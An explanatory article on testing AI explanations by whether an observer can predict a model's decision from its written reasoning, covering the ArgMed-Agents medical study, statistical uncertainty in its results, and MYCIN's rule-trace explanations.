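# Predicting a Model's Decisions from Its Written Reasoning as a Test of Explanation Quality

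## What does it mean to test an explanation by prediction?

Many AI systems can produce a written account of how they reach a decision. One way to measure the quality of such an account is to show it to an observer, either a person or another AI system, without the decision and see whether the observer can predict what the system decided. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such decisions understandable to people, call the property being tested *simulatability*, which is how well an observer can predict a system's outputs, usually with the help of explanations. *ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used a test of this kind to compare large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, with a medical system that applies expert-written rules.

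A question from the United States medical licensing exam shows how the test works. A 22-year-old woman wants to stop smoking. She has smoked a pack a day for seven years, has failed to quit several times, stopped using nicotine lozenges because of headaches and insomnia, and has the eating disorder bulimia nervosa. The exam offers four next steps: diazepam (a sedative), a nicotine patch, varenicline (a drug that reduces the urge to smoke) and motivational interviewing (a counselling technique). In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) gave this question to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and told it to think step by step like a medical expert. The model discussed the dangers of bulimia and the failed attempts to quit, then concluded that the patient should see a mental health specialist, who could help with both problems. To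 test this reasoning as an explanation, someone could cut off the last line, where the model picks a letter, and ask an observer which option it picked.

None of the four options is a referral. Motivational interviewing comes closest, because it is the only one that involves talking to the patient, and the model chose it. The correct answer, according to the exam's key, is varenicline. Observers are scored only on whether they predict the model's decision, so one who says "motivational interviewing" gets the point, and one who knows the pharmacology and says "varenicline" does not.

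### The score

The text that the observer reads is a *reasoning record*: whatever a system writes down on the way to a decision. Take *N* cases. For case *i*, let $x_i$ be the question, $r_i$ the reasoning record, $d_i$ the system's decision, and $\hat{d}_i$ the observer's guess after reading $x_i$ and $r_i$. The *predictability score* is the share of cases in which guess and decision agree:

$$\text{predictability score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{d}_i = d_i]$$

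Each term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Accuracy has the same form, but it compares $d_i$ with the correct answer and involves no observer.

The smoking question shows that accuracy and predictability can differ widely. Liévin and colleagues also ran it with two differently worded instructions. The model chose varenicline under one and the nicotine patch under the other, and both times it named its choice in the body of the text. The three records therefore contain three different decisions, one of them correct, so accuracy is 1/3. An attentive observer could well guess all three, for a predictability score of 1. Someone who ignored the records and gave the medically correct answer each time would score 1/3.

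A prediction test can give full marks to an explanation of bad advice, which is consistent with early work on interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wanted a measure of explanation quality that did not depend on whether the explained prediction was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that people need to be able to interpret a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and that a test relying on the right answers lets evaluators' own ideas of what the model should have done influence the result.

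Accuracy does not show how a model reached its answer, which is what the record is meant to show. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen current models on medical questions. The best scored 94.7% on the licensing-exam set, where InstructGPT had scored less than 50% with a single prompt. The paper points out that a model can earn that score by working through the case, recognising the answer among the options, or remembering the question from its training data. When the models had to answer without the options, their mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. This is a good reason to examine how a model reached its answer. High accuracy also complicates the prediction test, because an observer who is good at medicine will predict most of an accurate model's decisions without reading the record.

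### The same case or a new one

In the smoking patient example, the observer predicts the decision on the same case the record describes. This is *same-case prediction*, which Hong and colleagues measured. In *new-case prediction*, the observer reads the record of one case and predicts the system's decision on a changed or related case. Researchers usually call this counterfactual simulatability.

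*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an explanation that misleads readers about how the model will answer a related question. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that, for religious reasons, people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca too, but when asked, it said no. The explanation was misleading even though it was coherent and its background facts were right.

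The two tasks differ in what the observer may know. In same-case prediction the decision has to stay hidden, because it is the thing to guess. In new-case prediction the experimenter can show it openly. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets this out formally: a predictor *P* receives the original input *x*, the model's answer *y*, the explanation *e* and the new input $x_{\text{cf}}$, and produces a guess

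$$\hat{y}_{\text{cf}} = P(x, y, e, x_{\text{cf}})$$

which counts as right if it equals the model's actual answer to $x_{\text{cf}}$. The same predictor also makes a guess without *e*, so that the experimenter can see what the explanation added.

The two kinds of prediction also require the observer to use the record differently. For the smoking patient, the observer only has to see which decision the text is leading to. For the pork belly question, the observer has to draw something general from the text, such as a rule or a sense of which facts count, and apply it to a new case. That is harder, and closer to what people usually want from an explanation. Same-case prediction takes less work to set up, since every existing record supplies one trial and nobody has to write new questions. But as Chen and colleagues remark, a person who wants to learn how a model behaves can hardly read its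 explanation of every input.

### What the observer reads

Reasoning records come in several kinds, which relate to the decision in different ways. InstructGPT's text about the smoking patient is a *chain of thought*, step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Liévin and colleagues had to ask for it with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Nananukul and Kejriwal note that current models write such text without being asked because their developers have trained them to.

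A *post-hoc explanation* is a justification the model writes after it has answered. It plays no part in reaching the decision, but researchers test it in the same way. Chen and colleagues tested both post-hoc explanations and chains of thought. They expected the chain of thought to reveal more, since it comes before the answer and can shape it, but it did not do substantially better.

Some systems divide the work among several copies of a language model, and the record is then an *agent dialogue*. In ArgMed-Agents, one copy proposes a treatment and another challenges it with set questions, such as whether the drug has side effects or whether there is an alternative. If the second copy rejects the proposal, the first must make a new argument, and if it accepts, that round of the dialogue ends. The record contains the whole exchange and a map of which argument attacks which.

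The fourth kind comes from a *knowledge-based clinical decision support system* rather than a language model. This software applies medical rules or guidelines, encoded by experts, to a patient's data. Its record is an *inference trace*, the list of facts and rules that the software used to reach its output. The trace matches the computation almost exactly. It is an open question whether a chain of thought does, and there is little reason to assume that a post-hoc explanation does.

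### Where the idea comes from

Simulatability was originally a property of models and did not involve explanations. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) described it as one sense in which a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed to produce the prediction. A short decision tree meets this standard, but Lipton noted that no type of model meets it automatically, because a person can no more step through a long enough list of rules than through a neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this sense for decision trees, limiting their depth so that a person can take in the whole tree.

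Nobody can step through a large language model in this way, so the test has to take a weaker form, in which the observer gets an explanation instead of the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim described this form in 2017. In *forward simulation*, people receive an explanation and an input and must say what the model will output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the output and must say what would have to change in the input to produce a different one. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the best evidence would come from a real application, such as doctors making diagnoses with the explanations at hand. They treated simulation tasks as a simplified substitute for when real experts are too few or too expensive.

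*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) then changed the counterfactual task. Thinking up an edit that flips a model's output takes creative effort, so Hase and Bansal made the edits themselves and asked people to predict the result. This is how researchers test new-case prediction today. Hase and Bansal argued that being able to predict a model's outputs matters because it indicates that a person understands why the model produces them.

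Testing an explanation by prediction is an appealing idea, and much of it is common sense. A nurse who has worked with a surgeon for years knows what the surgeon will ask for next, and a colleague who claims to understand the surgeon but is surprised every time has probably overestimated that understanding. Prediction is also useful in practice, because people who can anticipate a system know when to rely on it. And readers' predictions can be checked against what the system did, so the test doesn't rest on opinion. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to please their readers may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. Asking readers whether they like an explanation will not reveal this problem, but asking them to predict what the system did might.

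If understanding lets an observer predict, then failure to predict is evidence against understanding. Success is weaker evidence for it, because an observer can also guess correctly without understanding.

### Predictable, faithful, plausible

Predictability is easy to confuse with plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is *plausible* if it looks correct and convincing to a reader, and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg insisted on keeping these two properties separate. They gave the example of a judge who sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but doesn't reflect how the computer made its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

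Chen and colleagues use a model's raw weights to show that an explanation can be faithful without making the model predictable. The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. As an explanation, they are perfectly faithful because they are the process itself, but a human reader cannot use them to predict what the model will answer. A good predictability score therefore requires an explanation that is connected to the decision and that the observer can follow. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) makes a similar point when it treats simulation tasks as evidence about faithfulness and intelligibility together. A low score alone does not show which of them is missing.

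Experiments also show that plausible explanations don't necessarily help people predict a model's answers. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible people found a model's explanations and how well those explanations let people predict its answers to new questions. Hase and Bansal tested older explanation methods with trained undergraduates and likewise found that the students' ratings did not predict which explanations would help them.

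How predictability relates to faithfulness is more contested. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, build their test on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. In their example, a model assesses two patients for heart disease who differ only in age, and it gives different answers, so age must have mattered. An explanation of the first answer that leaves out age is unfaithful, and it also does not help the observer predict the second. This argument is persuasive for new cases, but it does not show that a record is faithful because someone can read off the decision on the case at hand. Inferring a shared process from matching outputs requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They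 found that much of the literature relies on this assumption, but they did not endorse it. It looks doubtful in medicine, where a physician and someone who has memorised the answer key can give the same answer to every question in an exam.

### From "understanding how" to "predicting what"

Hong and colleagues started from a definition in a technical report rather than from this literature. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (TR 29119-11, 2020), written mainly for software testers new to AI, defines explainability as the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result". It defines interpretability separately, in terms of understanding how the underlying technology works. Hong and colleagues derived their measure from the definition of explainability. They measure how far a language model's explanations "help users to predict LLM's decisions".

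Testing an explanation by prediction reverses the ISO/IEC definition. In that definition, the reader already has the result and wants to know how it came about. In the test, the observer has to guess the result, and how it came about matters only as far as it helps with the guess. A record containing only the letter of the chosen option would score a perfect 1 without explaining anything. Understanding how a result came about also doesn't guarantee good predictions. The same ISO/IEC glossary has an entry for probabilistic systems, whose outputs nobody can perfectly predict. An engineer might know exactly how such a system produced one result and still do badly at guessing the next.

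The test also doesn't measure the "level" of understanding, which comes in degrees within a single case, because a guess is only right or wrong. In the record about the smoking patient, InstructGPT never mentions varenicline. A clinician who noticed this would learn something important about how the model reached its advice and would have a good reason to distrust it. But the observer gets the same point for predicting "motivational interviewing" whether or not anyone notices the omission.

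## How did language models compare with a clinical decision support system?

Hong and colleagues' best language-model method was nearly as predictable as the rule-based clinical decision support system. An observer predicted 91 of 100 decisions from the method's records and 95 of 100 from the clinical system's. These figures come from the later of the paper's two versions. In the earlier version, the observers were students, and they did not try to predict the clinical system's decisions. Both versions are about ArgMed-Agents, a method that has a language model generate opposing arguments before it recommends a treatment. Its records differ considerably from an ordinary chain of thought, and the scores are hard to judge without knowing what the records contain.

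### How ArgMed-Agents reaches a decision

The language model serves mainly as a *generator*, which writes arguments for and against treatments, and a *verifier*, which checks them. A third component, the *reasoner*, tracks which arguments conflict and uses a *symbolic solver*, a conventional program that applies fixed logical rules, to determine which arguments can be accepted. The experiments used either OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the language model, with different instructions and examples for each role.

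The generator has to fill in a template. For a proposed treatment, the template has three premises: certain facts hold for the patient, the treatment has a certain goal, and a certain drug promotes that goal. The conclusion is that doctors should consider the drug. The verifier then puts four *critical questions* to the argument:

1. Is there evidence that the drug promotes the goal?
2. Does the drug have side effects for this patient?
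3. Can the drug achieve the goal?
4. Is there an alternative that would achieve the same goal?

The answers determine which arguments attack which. In this kind of logic, one argument *attacks* another if accepting the first is a reason to reject the second. If the drug has side effects, the generator writes an objection that attacks the proposal. If there is an alternative, the generator proposes it and also writes a comparison, which attacks the proposal for whichever drug compares worse. If there is no evidence for the drug, or it cannot achieve the goal, the proposal counts as attacking itself and can never be accepted.

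The verifier also applies critical questions to new arguments. For an objection about a side effect, it checks whether there is evidence for the side effect, whether it is unacceptable, and whether doctors could manage it. An objection about a harmless side effect is therefore dropped. Because this process could go on for a long time, Hong and colleagues limited the length of the dialogue and allowed at most four proposed treatments, one for each option in an exam question.

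The result is a graph with arguments as points and attacks as arrows. Two proposals for different drugs always attack each other, since the exam allows only one answer. The solver then looks for sets of arguments that hold together. By the standard definition, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, a set *S* is admissible if it meets two conditions, where $a \to b$ means that *a* attacks *b*:

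$$\text{no } a, b \in S \text{ have } a \to b; \qquad \text{if } c \to a \text{ for some } a \in S, \text{ then } b \to c \text{ for some } b \in S$$

The members of the set do not attack each other, and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. Rival proposals attack each other, so such a set can contain at most one drug.

Sometimes no acceptable set contains a drug. Hong and colleagues treat this as a sign that the language model has reached the limits of its knowledge. When they examined such cases, they found identifiable errors of clinical reasoning in 63%. About three quarters of the errors came from conflicting medical claims and the rest from missing knowledge.

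### The migraine patient

One of the paper's worked cases involves an 18-year-old woman with recurrent headaches. The pain is pulsating, usually on one side, and gets worse with light and noise. She also has essential tremor, which causes involuntary shaking. The question is which drug would prevent the headaches: ergotamine, verapamil, valproic acid or propranolol.

The generator starts with propranolol because it prevents migraine and also treats tremor. Critical questions about alternatives lead to proposals for verapamil and valproic acid. A critical question about side effects then leads to an objection to valproic acid, which can cause weight gain, hair loss and liver damage and can harm a fetus if the patient becomes pregnant. None of the arguments is for ergotamine.

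Applied to just the three proposals and this objection, the solver's rules eliminate valproic acid, because the objection attacks it and nothing attacks the objection. Propranolol and verapamil attack each other, so each can defend itself. The rules therefore accept the objection together with either propranolol or verapamil, and they give no reason to prefer one drug over the other.

The language model distinguishes propranolol from verapamil by writing that propranolol would also help with the tremor and verapamil would not. Under the method's rules, this comparison counts as an attack on verapamil, so the final decision is propranolol. The solver works out what follows from the comparison, but the medical judgment comes from the language model. A reader can therefore fully inspect the logic of every step except the one that settles the case, where they have to trust the language model's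 pharmacology much as they would with a chain of thought.

The transcript also contains contradictory claims about valproic acid. The drug might help with tremor according to the proposal, but might make it worse according to the objection. A clinician would want to know which is right, but the graph has only an arrow from one argument to the other.

An observer who saw only the proposals and the objection could only guess between two drugs. The whole dialogue makes the decision easy to predict, because three of its six arguments end by recommending propranolol. Whether such repetition explains the decision or gives it away is a separate problem. The order of the arguments is a poor guide to the decision. In another of the paper's cases, about a 14-year-old girl with frequent nosebleeds, the generator first proposes tranexamic acid, which stabilises blood clots, and later desmopressin, which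 raises the level of a clotting factor she may lack. The comparison favours desmopressin, so an observer who stopped at the first proposal would guess wrong.

### Fifty students

In the first version of the paper, the observers were 50 students in medical fields. Each answered four questions drawn from a pool of 20 cases. The students made 91 correct predictions out of 100 for ArgMed-Agents and 63 out of 100 for chain of thought.

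In the first version, the clinical decision support system served instead as the standard for a separate rating of traceability, meaning how well a reader can follow the steps that lead to a decision. ArgMed-Agents received 4.2 out of 5 and chain of thought 2.8. This version includes human predictions for two kinds of language-model record but none for the clinical decision support system, which the language models were supposed to match.

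### A language model as the observer

The later version fills that gap, but without the students. Hong and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of United States medical licensing exam questions. They fine-tuned a language model (trained it further for a particular task) and had it predict each system's decision from that system's record. The record was the complete dialogue and the graph of attacks for ArgMed-Agents, and the inference trace for the clinical system.

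Hong's team had built the clinical system to help with treatment decisions for complex diseases such as cancer, neurological disorders and infections. They assumed that such a system is explainable, and used its score as the level they hoped ArgMed-Agents would approach.

The table shows the predictability scores and each method's accuracy on 300 MedQA questions, which comes from another part of the paper. "Direct" means that the model was not told to reason step by step, and the record is the explanation it gave with its answer.

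| System | Record | Predictability score | Accuracy on MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Direct | 0.53 | 52.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Chain of thought | 0.59 | 48.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | ArgMed-Agents | 0.87 | 62.1% |
| GPT-4 | Direct | 0.68 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 | Chain of thought | 0.73 | 71.4% |
| GPT-4 | ArgMed-Agents | 0.91 | 83.3% |
| Knowledge-based system | Inference trace | 0.95 | not reported |

ArgMed-Agents raised the score by 0.28 over chain of thought for GPT-3.5 and by 0.18 for GPT-4. The type of record seems to have mattered more than the strength of the model. GPT-3.5 with ArgMed-Agents was easier to predict than GPT-4 with chain of thought, even though it got fewer questions right. This is the clearest evidence in the table that the score does not simply measure accuracy.

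The two direct scores suggest otherwise, because they are almost identical to the models' accuracy (0.53 and 52.7% for GPT-3.5, 0.68 and 67.8% for GPT-4). An observer who ignored the record and always gave the medically correct answer would produce this pattern. The match may be a coincidence, since the two columns come from samples of different sizes and the observer is unlikely to have known every answer, but there is no way to tell from the table.

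ArgMed-Agents scored 0.91 in both versions of the paper, although the observers changed from students to a language model and the sample grew from 20 cases to 100. Chain of thought scored 0.63 with the students, and 0.59 or 0.73 with the language model, depending on which version of GPT wrote the record.

The last column has no figure for the clinical system because Hong and colleagues did not report how often its decisions were correct. They compared it with the language models on how predictable its decisions were, so a hospital can't use the study to determine which gives better advice.

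### Could the differences be chance?

Each score in the table comes from 100 questions, and another 100 would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formulas for the size of this effect. The standard error of a score *p* from *N* independent cases, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores, are

$$\mathrm{SE}(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(p_A - p_B) = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(p_A)^2 + \mathrm{SE}(p_B)^2}$$

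The standard error is $\sqrt{0.91 \times 0.09 / 100} \approx 0.029$ for ArgMed-Agents with GPT-4 and $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 100} \approx 0.022$ for the clinical system. The difference between their predictability scores, 0.95 and 0.91, is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.036. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.11. The result is compatible with the clinical system being anywhere from 3 points less predictable to 11 points more predictable than ArgMed-Agents.

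The advantage over chain of thought is much better supported. It is 0.18 for GPT-4, with a standard error of about 0.053 and an interval from 0.08 to 0.28, and it is larger for GPT-3.5. Chain of thought beat direct answers by only 0.05 and 0.06, with standard errors of 0.064 and 0.070, so telling the models to think step by step may not have made them more predictable.

These formulas are approximations that work best with large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested them on simulated data with 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is more reliable when a score is close to 0 or 1. The Wilson interval is 0.84 to 0.95 for ArgMed-Agents and 0.89 to 0.98 for the clinical system, so the two ranges overlap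 for more than half their length.

A more powerful comparison might be possible, because all the systems seem to have answered the same 100 questions. Miller recommends comparing two systems question by question in such a case, since some questions are easy for both and this shared variation cancels out. Hong and colleagues did not publish results for individual questions, but it is possible to work out the most favourable case for the clinical system. Suppose the observer predicted all 91 of the decisions that it got right for ArgMed-Agents, and four more. Then the systems differ on four questions, and the clinical system wins all four. If neither system were really more predictable, each of the four would be like a coin toss, and all four would fall the same way one time in eight. That is too often to rule out chance. (Miller's approximate formula would just call this result significant,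 which is a good illustration of what Bowyer and colleagues were worried about.)

These results don't show that the two systems are equally predictable. The observer made nine mistakes with ArgMed-Agents and five with the clinical system, and the difference would be worth knowing if those rates held in a larger sample. An experimenter using separate samples would need more than 600 questions for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.91 and 0.95. MedQA has enough questions for this, with over 12,000 in English.

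The student results need a further correction. There were 100 predictions for each method but only 20 cases, so several students must have read the same record. If a record makes the decision obvious, all of them will probably predict it, and if it is confusing, all of them may struggle. Their answers are not independent, and 100 of them carry less information than answers about 100 different cases would. The standard correction multiplies the standard error by

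$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of answers per case and ρ, a number that normally lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly answers about the same case resemble one another. How large ρ gets depends on the material. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at about 0.74 for school mathematics problems made from the same template, and at only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project.

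Nobody has published ρ for the students. If each method's 100 predictions were spread evenly over the 20 cases, *m* is 5. The gap between 0.91 and 0.63 is 0.28. Its standard error is 0.056 if the answers are independent, 0.097 if ρ is 0.5, and 0.125 if students who read the same record always gave equally good predictions. Even in that extreme case, the gap is slightly more than two standard errors, so the students' advantage with ArgMed-Agents is probably real. Its size is much less certain than it would be with 200 independent answers. Each student also answered four questions, so a few unusually careful or careless readers could have shifted the result a little further.

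The standard errors also leave out the variation from asking a language model the same question more than once, as it can write different reasoning each time. Hong and colleagues set the *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, to zero. This makes a model's output more repeatable, but Miller advises against doing it merely to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour. He prefers to collect several answers to each question and average them. In a study of explanations, collecting several answers would also show whether a model that reaches the same decision twice gives the same reasons for it.

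### What the papers leave out

Larger samples would not settle what the scores mean, because that depends on parts of the experiment that neither version describes.

Neither version includes a condition in which the observer sees only the question, so we can't tell how much of the 0.91 or the 0.95 came from the record and how much the observer would have got right without it.

It is also unclear whether the experimenters removed the final answer from the records. In the paper's migraine case, the graph ends in a box with the decision to consider propranolol, and the later version says that the record for ArgMed-Agents included the complete dialogue and the graph. The observer only had to copy the decision if that box was left in, and could still use the comparisons if it was removed. The clinical system's trace raises the same problem, since the last step in a chain of rules is normally the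 recommendation.

Hong and colleagues do not describe what data they used to fine-tune the observer. If the training examples included ArgMed-Agents dialogues with the decisions attached, the observer could have learned where in the dialogue to look, and its score would partly reflect practice with the format. Training on exam questions would have made the observer better at answering them without help. Either kind of training could change the ranking in the table, and a human reader would not have had the same training.

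The paper does not explain how the clinical system handled the MedQA questions. MedQA covers what a new doctor in the United States should know, from bleeding disorders to giving up smoking. The clinical system was fully functional, but it was designed to support treatment decisions in certain complex diseases. To produce a trace for an exam question, it would need guidelines on the subject, a description of the patient in its own format and some way to turn its output into one of four options. The team may have chosen questions that suited the system, or added rules so that it could answer them. The system may also have covered only some of the 100 questions. In that case, the 0.95 would come from a smaller and probably easier set, and the calculation above would understate its uncertainty.

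ArgMed-Agents doesn't cover every case either, because it sometimes reaches no acceptable decision. Hong and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 cases ended this way, or whether the observer had to predict them.

### The authors' conclusion and later work

Hong and colleagues describe ArgMed-Agents with GPT-4 as "closely approaching" the explainability of the knowledge-based clinical decision support system. They conclude that the method significantly enhances the explainability of language models and enables users "to better understand and predict the models' decisions". They also suggest that argumentation can bridge the gap between black-box models and fully transparent, knowledge-based systems.

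The improvement over chain of thought supports part of this claim. It appeared in both versions, with very different observers, and is too large to attribute to chance. The comparison with the clinical system is weaker evidence. The gap of 0.04 is small, but with 100 questions even a gap twice that size would be hard to detect. The statement about users goes beyond the later experiment, which had no human users. The students in the first version are better evidence for that point, but the experiment tested only whether they could predict decisions, not whether they understood them.

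Hong and colleagues also found that, in many cases, the clinical system's reasoning matched part of the ArgMed-Agents graph, and the rest of the graph consisted of arguments about the options that were not chosen. They count this in the method's favour, because patients may want to know why they are not getting another treatment. This is an advantage, but the predictability score cannot capture it, because a record that dealt only with the chosen drug would be just as easy to predict from, and possibly easier.

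Later papers have cited ArgMed-Agents without testing its measure. Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) include it in a review of twelve frameworks for clinical AI, in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*. They accurately summarise the measure as an evaluator's ability to predict decisions from reasoning records, but do not use it. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) presents ArgMed-Agents as an alternative to current clinical decision support systems, which it describes as often black boxes. Hong and colleagues had chosen such a system as their example of transparency. Both descriptions can be right, because clinical decision support systems include machine-learning models as well as software that follows written rules. A score of 0.95 for one rule-based system is little evidence about the other systems.

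None of these papers reports a replication, and the measure has not become standard. Villarroya-Martínez (2026) cites ArgMed-Agents in a doctoral proposal, *Application of Artificial Intelligence for the Retrieval, Processing and Generation of Knowledge*, and notes that researchers still have no shared metrics or benchmarks for the quality of arguments. She plans to develop some for medicine. Her list includes whether a reader can trace a conclusion back to its evidence, whether the system deals with counterarguments and whether its reasoning holds up when the evidence changes slightly, but it does not include predicting the decision from the record.

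## Why is a rule-based system's record easy to predict from?

Software of this kind should score high, as the clinical system did with 0.95, because anyone who correctly applies its rules to the facts about the patient will reach the same decision.

Hong and colleagues published little about how their clinical system works, so this section uses MYCIN, an older and better documented system, as a guide. Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious bacterial infections such as meningitis. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes its parts. A knowledge base holds facts, such as which parts of the body are normally sterile, and if-then rules from medical experts. A separate store holds the doctor's answers about the current patient and the program's own conclusions. A rule interpreter, now usually called an *inference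 engine*, picks a rule, checks whether its conditions hold and, if they do, adds the conclusion to the store.

MYCIN works backwards from a goal. To identify the organism causing an infection, it looks for rules that could give the answer and turns their conditions into new goals. If it has no rule for a goal, it prompts the doctor for the information. Along the way it records an inference trace, which lists each goal, the rules it tried and, when a rule failed, the reason.

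### A decision worked out by hand

Three rules are enough to show what a trace offers a reader. Suppose a toy system, far cruder than real practice, has these rules for Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that ticks spread:

1. If the patient has early Lyme disease, the antibiotics doxycycline and amoxicillin are candidates.
2. If the patient is under 8, doxycycline is no longer a candidate.
3. If exactly one candidate is left, recommend it.

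The patient is a six-year-old with early Lyme disease. Rule 1 applies and produces two candidates. Rule 2 also applies, because six is less than eight, and removes doxycycline. That leaves amoxicillin, so rule 3 recommends it.

If an experimenter cut the last line off this trace, the reader could still work out the answer, because only one drug is left and rule 3 allows only one action for it. The reader doesn't need medical knowledge either. If the drugs were called X and Y, the reader would arrive at Y just as easily.

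In symbols, let *K* be the rules, *F* the facts about the patient and *E* the fixed procedure that the engine follows. The decision is then

$$d = E(K, F)$$

and a reader who has *K* and *F* can carry out *E* by hand. The rules and facts *entail* the decision, meaning that if the engine follows them, no other decision is possible. The reader does have to trust that the trace is complete. If a fourth rule had added another antibiotic and the trace left it out, rule 3 would not apply and the prediction would be wrong.

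### Entailed and generated records

A language model produces its record and its decision in the same way. It writes the reasoning *r* piece by piece, and then the decision, with the reasoning now part of its input:

$$d \sim p_\theta(d \mid x, r)$$

Here *x* is the question and θ stands for the model's weights. The reasoning affects the probabilities, often strongly, but nothing guarantees that the option it supports has probability 1. A chain of thought could argue flawlessly for amoxicillin and end by choosing doxycycline, because the argument entails only that amoxicillin is the right drug given its premises, not that the model will pick it. A rule-based system doesn't have this gap, because its engine acts on whatever the rules conclude.

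At temperature zero, the decision depends almost entirely on the question and the reasoning, but the model's weights determine how, and no reader can work through those. Some generated records, like InstructGPT's text about the smoking patient, don't identify any of the options as the answer.

A language model can still score well. ArgMed-Agents came close to the clinical system, and a chain of thought that plainly favours one drug will usually end with that drug. But an engineer can inspect a rule-based system's software to establish that a complete rule trace determines the decision. For a language model, somebody has to test experimentally whether the written reasoning predicts the decision, and the result may not hold for the next model.

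### "Why" and "how"

MYCIN's developers used the trace to let doctors question the program. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter on the project, the feature began as a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language Lisp. At the team's weekly meetings, people saw that doctors could use it too if the rule appeared in English. Randall Davis later turned it into two commands, WHY and HOW.

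Scott and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program prints its current goal, which is to determine the category of the organism, and what it has already established: the organism is rod-shaped, has a negative Gram stain (a laboratory test that sorts bacteria into two groups) and can live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up a level and shows that the category will help to identify the organism. Typing HOW moves down a level and shows where a finding came from. For the oxygen finding, the program prints another rule, and for the Gram stain it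 prints "You said so" with the number of the question.

The doctor can therefore predict what MYCIN will conclude from a "no" before typing it. The 0.8 measures how strongly the rule's author believed the conclusion. MYCIN will draw that conclusion, with that weight, every time the conditions hold, so an observer can be sure of its output even when no one is sure about the patient.

### What the rules leave out

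Being able to follow MYCIN's rules was not enough for teaching. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) describes building GUIDON, a tutoring program that used the rules to teach medical students. He had expected MYCIN's explanations to work for teaching too, and was surprised by how little they could help a student.

His best-known example is a rule against giving tetracycline to patients under 8. (Doxycycline belongs to the same family of drugs, so the toy system's second rule is a version of this one.) The drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason. Someone reading the trace can predict that a six-year-old won't get tetracycline without knowing what the harm would be.

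The reason for a rule matters most in unusual cases. Clancey points out that experts can break a rule in difficult situations because they can reason about what justifies it. A doctor who knows the rule exists because the drug stains children's teeth might still give it to a child with a life-threatening infection that nothing else will treat. Knowing only the rule, the doctor couldn't weigh the risk of stained teeth against the danger of the infection.

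Another MYCIN rule lists certain bacteria as possible causes of meningitis in patients treated with steroids. It leaves out the reason, which is that steroids weaken the immune response and let bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* calls such missing reasons "support knowledge".

A reader can also infer reasons from a trace where there are none. MYCIN tries the rules for a given goal in numerical order. Rule 535 concerns alcoholism and rule 543 concerns steroids, so the program can ask about alcohol first only because of the numbering. A student might mistake the order of the questions for a lesson in diagnosis.

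Physicians were not much better than MYCIN at justifying rules. Clancey found that they often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or came up with a rationale only slowly and tentatively. Justifications also have no obvious stopping point. The full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds, which few doctors need.

A false justification can still be useful. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited the explanation, but a student who believes it will still make the right prediction. Clancey had once thought of justifications as objective documentation of why a rule is correct, but in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) he saw them as accounts of why somebody wrote the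 rule. Such accounts help others to interpret and improve the rule but don't prove it right.

### Putting the reasons back

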